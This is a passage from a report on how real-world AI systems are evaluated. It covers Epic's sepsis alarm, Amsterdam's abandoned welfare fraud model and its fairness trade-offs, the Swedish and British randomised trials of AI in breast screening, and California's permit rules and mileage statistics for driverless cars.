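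The four-site study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a standard blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on their scores. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would cut the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Staff may well recognise these patients without the alarm, since they are already very ill on arrival, but a hospital shouldn't expect the alarm to detect them.

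Another problem is that staff could see the alerts during the study. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help turn the patient into a recorded case and then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the new model went into use. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from staff.

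The good results came from testing the model on new patients at hospitals where it had been retrained, so they show that Epic's method works when a hospital retrains the model, but they don't show that one fixed model works everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version, without retraining it, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Graded once per stay, the model had a respectable AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every correct one.

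But the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so nurses and doctors can get several alarms during one stay. Tuttle and colleagues argue that grading it once per stay makes it look more accurate than it is. In their own analysis by stay, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, which ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those patients went home within hours and had little time to set off a false alarm. They then graded the model for each hour of a stay, checking whether the highest score from the previous two hours predicted sepsis within the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for each correct one.

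This second method is too strict in some cases, since it counts a useful warning ten hours ahead as false. The retrained models also did better by similar methods, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at the four sites. Even with these models, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Hospitals often mute alerts for a while after the first one, which reduces interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

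### Whether patients do better

Testing a model on stored records is a cheap and safe way to reject a bad one, and the Michigan researchers needed no new equipment or patients to do it. The records can also show how many alerts a ward should expect at each threshold. But they cover what happened without the alarm, so they can't show whether it would help. To help, it has to reach someone who hasn't yet recognised the sepsis, that person has to believe it and act sooner, and the earlier treatment has to make a difference.

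Even a warning before onset may come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the typical correct alarm came 3.4 hours before that point. The comparison is rough, because clinicians reading a case description have fewer distractions than those on a busy ward. But it suggests many warnings before onset would still come after an attentive doctor had begun treatment.

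Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that found a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model. It compared a hospital system before and after the first version was introduced, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. However, the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die. If doctors then start diagnosing another 50 patients with mild sepsis, of whom two die, the death rate falls from 20% to about 15% even though no lives were saved.

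Other evidence is less encouraging. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the first version of the alarm. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, covered a range of sepsis prediction and recognition tools and found no demonstrated effect on adults' deaths or length of stay. The evidence was weak, so some of these tools may still save lives. But false alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take staff away from other patients, and a hospital can't assume that the benefits outweigh these harms. Finding out would require comparing similar patients treated with and without the alarm, ideally in a randomised trial.

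Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run any such model silently on their own patients before letting it alert staff, and to budget for monitoring it afterwards. This advice would help even hospitals that adopted the alarm years ago. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

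## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare fraud model

Amsterdam acted faster on bad results. It abandoned Smart Check, a model it had built to select welfare applications for investigation, after a few months' pilot in 2023. It also let outsiders examine what had gone wrong. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model and published its findings in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

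Few public bodies are as open as Amsterdam. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare fraud model singled out vulnerable groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare.

### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send a suspicious one to investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The city wanted to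 investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them by having the model do the caseworker's first check. It projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

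The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. The label could apply to honest mistakes as well as fraud. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with one group of people, the model could learn that bias.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but there are several ways to measure that. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model:

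| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

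The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It could also calculate this measure by checking only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the others were in order. But the city's choice made the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who did not need investigating, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The two figures differ because a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in this data needed investigating.

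### Reweighting the data

In 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few developers do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

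To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contains 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50 cases that needed investigating. Swapping the weights for the remaining applicants, so that the 60 Western ones count as 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25, gives 50 in each group that did not. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to rely on characteristics that merely reflect nationality.

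In testing, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and the city found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and also between full-time parents and people without children, a comparison the city had not checked. As with tools for predicting reoffending, an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure when base rates differ between groups. Lighthouse slightly overstates this when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, because a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once.

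Before the pilot, the city stated in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the government's Algorithm Register that the model could judge better than a member of staff which applications to investigate, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city had some evidence for both capability claims, but only from past applications.

### The welfare recipients' objections

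The city had also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After a presentation and discussions with the developers, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council also objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of democratic control, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

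The developers removed age and some other characteristics but continued the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to approve. The council's view may have been more typical than his comment suggests. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which benefit recipients rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust.

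Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said that reweighting by nationality could still leave a model biased against, say, migrant women, and that the city would have trouble noticing bias in such small groups. He also objected to judging people by behaviour that nobody can predict, which is part of the general case against predictive optimization. That objection applies less to Smart Check, because an application already either contains an error or doesn't when the model scores it.

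Elected politicians had little say in the project. City council members learned of it only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

### The pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot, all between April and August 2023. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The journalists' articles report that the model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and that a similar share of its flags were correct. The articles don't give the number of flagged or confirmed applications, although Lighthouse has put the underlying data online.

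The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a combination of characteristics is twice as common among applications that need investigating as among the rest. If half of all applications need investigating, two-thirds of those with the combination do, so a model trained on such data gives them a score of about 0.67. If only 7% of applications need investigating, about 13% of those with the combination do, but the model still gives them 0.67, which is above the threshold, and flags them. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

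In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities, and women 22% more often than men, reversing the first version's biases. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often, so the pilot didn't show that the model was less fair than the process it replaced.

The trial also didn't settle how biased the model was. If the model wrongly flagged 100 people, a 22% gap would mean about 55 women and 45 men. With equal numbers of men and women applying, an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large by chance more than a third of the time. This may be why the city's account calls the bias analysis inconclusive while Lighthouse describes the model as biased. Lighthouse correctly reports that the errors fell unevenly, but a sample of this size may not show whether that would continue.

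The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because sources disagree about who screened the applications. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse says that the model fully replaced the old screening. The register entry suggests how both could be partly true. Investigators checked each flagged application before starting a full investigation, and benefits staff handled the rest and could still refer any that worried them. People therefore saw the applications only after the model had sorted them, so nobody could compare its choices with those a caseworker would have made alone. The claim that the model was no better than caseworkers seems to mean no better than their earlier record, and the applications may have changed since then.

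The city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam also says, more favourably, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. This and Lighthouse's account could both be right if they count false positives differently. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, caseworkers flag 70, 42 of them wrongly, and the model flags 100, 55 of them wrongly. The model is wrong in 55% of its flags, compared with 60% for caseworkers, but it subjects 13 more people to a needless investigation. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, so by its own reasoning the increase in people wrongly flagged matters more. Lighthouse's account is also better supported, since the city's summary gives no numbers.

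In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

### From a correct prediction to a benefit

Even a fair and accurate Smart Check might not have helped anyone. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that an institution that starts using predictions is changing its policy, and that evaluators should measure the effects of the change. In one of their examples, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising students with the help of data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. In another, a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out seems to have had little or no effect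 on their success. In a randomised employment trial, some caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions for helping jobseekers, but they largely ignored them.

According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city's stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the excess. An accuracy test counts every correctly flagged applicant as a true positive, whether or not the flag helps them avoid debt. Suppose the model correctly flags an applicant who forgot to list a savings account. If an investigator corrects the form within a week, the applicant gets the right amount from the start and avoids a debt. If a caseworker would have noticed the missing account anyway, the model has added nothing. If the investigation takes two months, the applicant may have to go into debt to pay rent.

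The effect also depends on what staff do with the score. A phone call asking about missing paperwork would burden an applicant much less than a home visit, and the city could switch to calls without improving the model. De Zwart suggested a different use for an algorithm, finding people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

Testing whether a model helps requires comparing it with what the institution would otherwise do. Liu and colleagues call this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from earlier research. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned each application to be screened first by the model or by a caseworker. A year later, it could have compared the two groups' debts, needless investigations and waits for a first payment. The pilot's four stated goals were better detection, a lower proportion of false positives, less bias and more transparency. None was about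 debt, so even a successful pilot would not have tested whether the model achieved its main purpose.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. If the projected savings were realistic, a one-in-four chance of achieving them for one year would have justified the expense, which supports the officials who thought the attempt worth making. But Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact people in person. The projection also assumed that the model would outperform the caseworkers, and any needless investigations burdened the applicants.

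### What made it possible to stop

The city had set only loose conditions in advance. It said that the model should be less biased and more effective than the existing process, and the developers knew that the project would end if they could not correct the bias. But the register entry doesn't specify how much bias would be too much, or how much better than a caseworker the model had to be. Groot Wassink required certainty that there was no unwanted discrimination, but no test on a limited number of people can establish that, and taken literally, the condition would also rule out the caseworkers.

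A more useful rule would have given numbers. For example, the city could have committed to stopping if the model flagged more people than caseworkers did, or if one group's false positive share was over 25% higher than another's after 400 wrong flags. Collecting 400 wrong flags in a live pilot would have harmed too many people, but the city could have repeated its 2022 method, in which flags had no consequences. De Koning's extra 12 months could also have worked this way, although the Participation Council's objection to the use of personal data would still have applied.

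Groot Wassink stopped the pilot before the final evaluation reached a city council committee in early 2024. The detailed outside analysis appeared more than a year later, so publication did not cause his decision. The prospect of scrutiny does seem to have mattered, since he later told the council that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been very hard to justify and that other parties would rightly have objected. An algorithm had already played a leading part in a national childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

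The outside analysis was possible because the city cooperated. Privacy law prevented it from handing over applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse Reports knows of. The arrangement is weaker than direct access because the journalists had to trust the totals. When officials reran parts of the city's own analysis, they could not reproduce all of its results, though the differences did not change the main findings.

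The project's structure probably helped Amsterdam stop it more than any written criterion did. The pilot was temporary, so continuing it required a new decision, and the caseworkers were still there to take the work back. Existing city teams had built the model, so the city had no vendor contract to cancel, unlike the school districts that had leased or bought weapons scanners. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) recommend that institutions decide in stages whether to reject a system, only pilot it or use it more widely, while they can still pause or redesign the project. The paper sets no universal thresholds, so each institution would still have to choose its own.

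Going back to caseworkers did not solve the problem of bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the old process had its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that it was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to assess applicants again, but was still considering what it had learned. The register entry for the model would not help another city learn from the pilot. As last updated by the city in September 2025, the entry marked the model as out of use and gave no results, but still listed better judgement than staff among the model's advantages.

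## Randomised trials of AI in breast cancer screening

Researchers in Sweden have tested AI in breast cancer screening with the kind of randomised comparison that Amsterdam's pilot lacked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. Radiologists read one group's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in the usual way and the other group's with the help of AI. The researchers then waited about two years to find out which cancers each method had missed.

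### Double reading, with and without AI

Screening finds cancer in only five or six women in every thousand, so a radiologist may look at nearly 200 normal mammograms for each one that shows a tumour. To catch more tumours, some European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. If they disagree, other readers usually decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) points out that using two readers doubles the labour, most of which is spent on normal images. Even with double reading, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

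MASAI uses Transpara, a commercial software product that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads each mammogram that scores 1 to 9, and two radiologists read each mammogram that scores 10. The software also helps radiologists spot suspicious areas.

MASAI therefore tested a claim about radiologists and software working together under a fixed procedure. Other uses of such software need their own evidence. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's result, and the software acted as a third reader that could refer a case for further discussion. This can find more cancers, but it saves no reading. Researchers in Norway have proposed having radiologists read only the images that software scores as high-risk. On 30,724 stored examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that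 screening had found. MASAI can't show whether that would be safe, because a radiologist looked at every image.

### Cancers found, false positives and workload

The researchers' first concern was that AI might make screening worse, since most images would no longer have a second reader. Healthcare in Europe reports that they required the AI group to find at least three cancers per 1,000 women. This minimum was loose, because a programme that normally finds five cancers per 1,000 could have missed almost two of them and still passed. Amsterdam set no such numerical limit for its welfare model.

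Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published the trial's first results, covering 80,033 women, in 2023 in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that stage the trial showed only that detection had not declined. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both. Roughly one recall in four led to a cancer diagnosis.

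Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) later reported results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The gap in detection had widened to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI against 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% in cancers detected, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. False positives had still not risen significantly, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. A 44% cut from the two readings per woman in double reading leaves about 1.12, so only about one woman in eight had a second reader. The saving in hours was probably smaller, because the images still read twice were the suspicious ones.

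The Norwegian simulation predicted that slightly fewer cancers would be detected with AI, whereas in MASAI more were detected. The two procedures differ, but a simulation on stored images also relies on the assumption that radiologists will judge each image as they did before. In MASAI, radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings, perhaps because high AI scores led them to look more closely at the images that showed cancer.

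### Why interval cancers matter more

An interval cancer is a cancer that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. Interval cancers were the main outcome of the MASAI trial and the last outcome to be reported.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery that does not help the woman. Suppose one programme finds an extra tumour that would have become a lump within a year, and another finds one that the woman would never have noticed. Both programmes have found one more cancer, but only the first will have one fewer interval cancer.

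Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported these results in January:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
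| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

All the differences favour AI, but the drop in interval cancers is small compared with the rise in detection. Radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. On these figures, about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. The others might have been found at that screening, years later or never. The true proportion could be quite different, since both groups together had only about 175 interval cancers.

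The position paper says that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it treats as a sign of real benefit. This is somewhat reassuring, because overdiagnosis is a particular worry with in-situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. But small invasive tumours may also be overdiagnosed, because some of them might never have spread.

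The higher sensitivity doesn't show whether the extra cancers were harmful either, because the calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success. With AI, the detection rate was 6.4 and the interval cancer rate was 1.55, so sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

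### What "non-inferior" means

Gommers and colleagues call the interval cancer rate with AI "non-inferior" to the rate with double reading, meaning that the trial ruled out, with 95% confidence, a rate more than 20% higher. The 20% margin was set in advance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so AI narrowly passed.

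The range also includes 1, so a 12% fall could easily be due to chance, and the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Researchers would need about 1.2 million women, more than ten times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall of that size.

Non-inferiority is a sensible standard for a method with another advantage, in this case the 44% cut in reading. The size of the margin is a value judgement. A 20% increase would mean about 350 more interval cancers per million women screened. A health service short of radiologists might accept that risk more readily than one with plenty.

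### How far the result carries

MASAI tested one product in one country, with experienced radiologists. Less experienced radiologists might trust a low score too readily. The trial also compared AI-supported screening with double reading, which not every clinic uses. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace, and an American clinic would need to know whether AI helps that one radiologist.

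The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian records. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, this would halve the share of those cancers read by only one radiologist. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the update did not help with the cancers that radiologists had missed. A hospital can be fairly confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, although a test on stored images can't measure how its radiologists will respond to the new scores.

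There is no result yet on deaths, and MASAI is probably too small to provide one. British screening covers about 2.1 million women a year and helps to prevent about 1,300 deaths, or one for every 1,600 or so women screened, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Xinhua news agency. If AI made screening 10% better at preventing deaths, it would prevent one more death for every 16,000 women screened. That would be about three fewer deaths in MASAI's AI group, a difference too small for any statistical test to distinguish from chance.

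### EDITH

A much larger British trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), should show whether the Swedish results hold for other products. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the trial's registry entry, it will include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres and compare three procedures:

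- Two experts read each mammogram without AI.
- One expert reads the mammogram and the AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed, in place of a second reader.
- The AI scores the mammogram first, and one or two experts read it depending on the score, much as in MASAI.

The trial randomly assigns each centre a procedure for each day, so everyone screened there that day gets the same one. It also randomly assigns which company's product each centre uses. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a Ghanaian newspaper report, says that four companies are taking part. With four products, each would read the mammograms of about 55,000 women under each AI procedure, about the size of MASAI's whole AI group. But each product would be used at only seven or eight centres, and a product might look good because its centres have better radiologists.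 The researchers therefore plan to run all the products on the same stored mammograms near the end of the trial. They will also check results by ethnicity, age, breast density and social background.

Women whose images the AI can't read, for example because of breast implants, will get ordinary double reading but still count in the AI group they were randomly assigned to. This is stricter than a developer's usual accuracy test, which can leave such images out, and it shows the results a health service would get from using the AI.

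EDITH sets two main standards for an AI procedure. To count as clinically meaningful, it must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, the gap in MASAI's first report. It must also lead to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, told the BBC that the researchers want to avoid both needless recalls and overdiagnosis. But the main analysis will come before the data on interval cancers, so the first results will provide little evidence about overdiagnosis. The later analysis should provide more, because it will include the cancers found at each woman's next screening. If AI only finds tumours earlier, fewer should remain to be found three years later, whereas overdiagnosed tumours would add to the total.

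The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women invited to take part that the AI is "as accurate at finding cancer in a mammogram as a human expert". EDITH's main comparison won't test this claim, because at least one expert also reads every image, but the study on stored mammograms will measure how accurate each product is by itself.

The trial has only just begun. When the British government announced it in February 2025, BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date, but recruitment began in November 2026, in Cambridge, the first of the 30 sites. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says it will take three years. If so, full figures on interval cancers, which EDITH counts for three years after screening, can't be available before late 2032. Zhang reports that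 the health service will change its procedures only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the present method. The government will have to decide whether the first results are enough evidence of that.

### What the answer costs, and where else it is worth having

MASAI took almost five years from screening the first woman to reporting the result on interval cancers, and AI companies can release several versions of a product in that time. Cost is less of an obstacle than time. EDITH has a budget of £10 million to £11 million, or only about £16 per woman, because the women are coming for screening anyway.

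Waiting has a downside for patients too. If British screening matched MASAI's increase of 1.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women screened, radiologists would find nearly 3,000 more cancers a year, though some would be overdiagnosed. There is also a shortage of radiologists, but the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that the trial won't solve it in the short term.

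A cheaper option is to introduce the software and study what happens, as researchers did in Germany for *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The position paper cites two studies without random assignment in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Such studies can be large and quick, but they are easier to misread. For instance, if radiologists tend to turn the software on for images that already worry them, the AI group will contain more cancers whether or not the software helps.

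The MASAI trial was worth the wait in Sweden, because a bad screening method can go unnoticed for years. If a radiologist misses a tumour and the woman finds a lump 18 months later, nobody can tell from her case alone whether a second reader would have seen it. There is less reason to make every country wait for its own trial now that MASAI's results are available. EDITH is easier to justify because it tests other products and gives two-thirds of its participants AI-assisted reading in the meantime. Its mammograms, with their known outcomes, could also be used to check later versions of the software, provided that developers haven't trained on them.

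Randomised trials can also test other claims about AI if there are many similar cases, if it is fair to choose at random who gets the system, and if the outcome is clear before the software is obsolete. Researchers have already run randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that used AI to pick out women with normal mammograms but high risk scores, then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or not. Hospitals could test a sepsis alarm by switching it on in randomly chosen wards, and would know within weeks how many patients had died. Trials of coding assistants can be quicker still, because the outcome may be just the time a task takes.

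Randomised trials work poorly for rare events. Even with 175 interval cancers, MASAI could only narrow AI's effect on their rate to between a 35% fall and an 18% rise. For a harm a hundred times rarer, a trial would need more than ten million people to be as precise. A school district could not use one to find out whether a weapons detector prevents shootings. Trials are also less informative for general-purpose chatbots, because people use them for thousands of tasks and results for one task reveal little about the others. A health service could still trial a chatbot for one common purpose, such as advising patients whether to see a doctor, if the developer agreed to keep the same version available throughout the trial.

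## Driverless cars and how much testing is enough

At 2013 rates, one person dies on American roads for about every 92 million miles driven. A company with a small test fleet could drive for years without a death even if its cars were much more dangerous than human drivers. It therefore can't drive enough miles before release to show that its cars kill fewer people. A randomised trial would need at least as many miles. California instead lets companies onto public roads in stages and asks for more evidence at each stage.

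### California's three permits

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. They apply to vehicles that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, at least under conditions that the company specifies, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. To offer an ordinary driverless car to the public, a company needs three permits in turn:

| Stage | Driver's seat | Evidence the company needs first |
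|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained person who can take over at any moment | Tests under controlled conditions that simulate the intended roads, and a safety case |
| Driverless testing | Empty | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, a safety case, and records of collisions, system failures and hard braking |
| Public deployment | Empty | 50,000 driverless miles, a safety case, and records of collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic |

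Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage instead of 50,000. Companies can't charge passengers during the two testing stages, and robotaxi companies also need permission from a separate state commission.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence" that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover 14 topics, including testing, maintenance, cybersecurity and the staff who help the cars remotely. For example, a company might argue that its cars can avoid a child who runs out from behind a parked van, and support this with simulations, trials on a closed track and records from the road.

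The compulsory safety case is probably the most important change. Under the earlier rules, a company had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies still have to certify this, but the DMV now also examines their reasons and can consult outside experts. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, contrasts this with the federal approach, where safety self-assessments are voluntary and have tended to be general descriptions of companies' products.

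The DMV grants a deployment permit if it concludes from the company's testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington points out that the rules don't define this term. A company therefore can't know in advance how safe its cars have to be, and outsiders can't check whether the DMV holds two companies to the same standard.

The DMV also has more ways to respond after it grants a permit. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the agency can now limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours.

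A company must apply again before it makes any of seven kinds of change, such as moving into a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For an ordinary car, this means at least 25,000 more test miles. A new version of the driving software does not require a new application, so a company can replace the software it tested to get the permit without repeating those miles. This avoids delaying safety fixes, but an update can also introduce new faults.

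### Why test miles can't show that deaths are rare

Suppose a car has a probability F of being involved in a death in any given mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small. To rule out a death rate of F with 95% confidence, a company must drive so far that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

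e^(−nF) = 0.05, so nF = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/F

After n miles without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile. This is the same rule that gave an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for a system with no failures in 10,000 runs.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

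All this would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are somewhat better takes much longer, because the company then has to distinguish two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated both distances for three kinds of event:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match that rate | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
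| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

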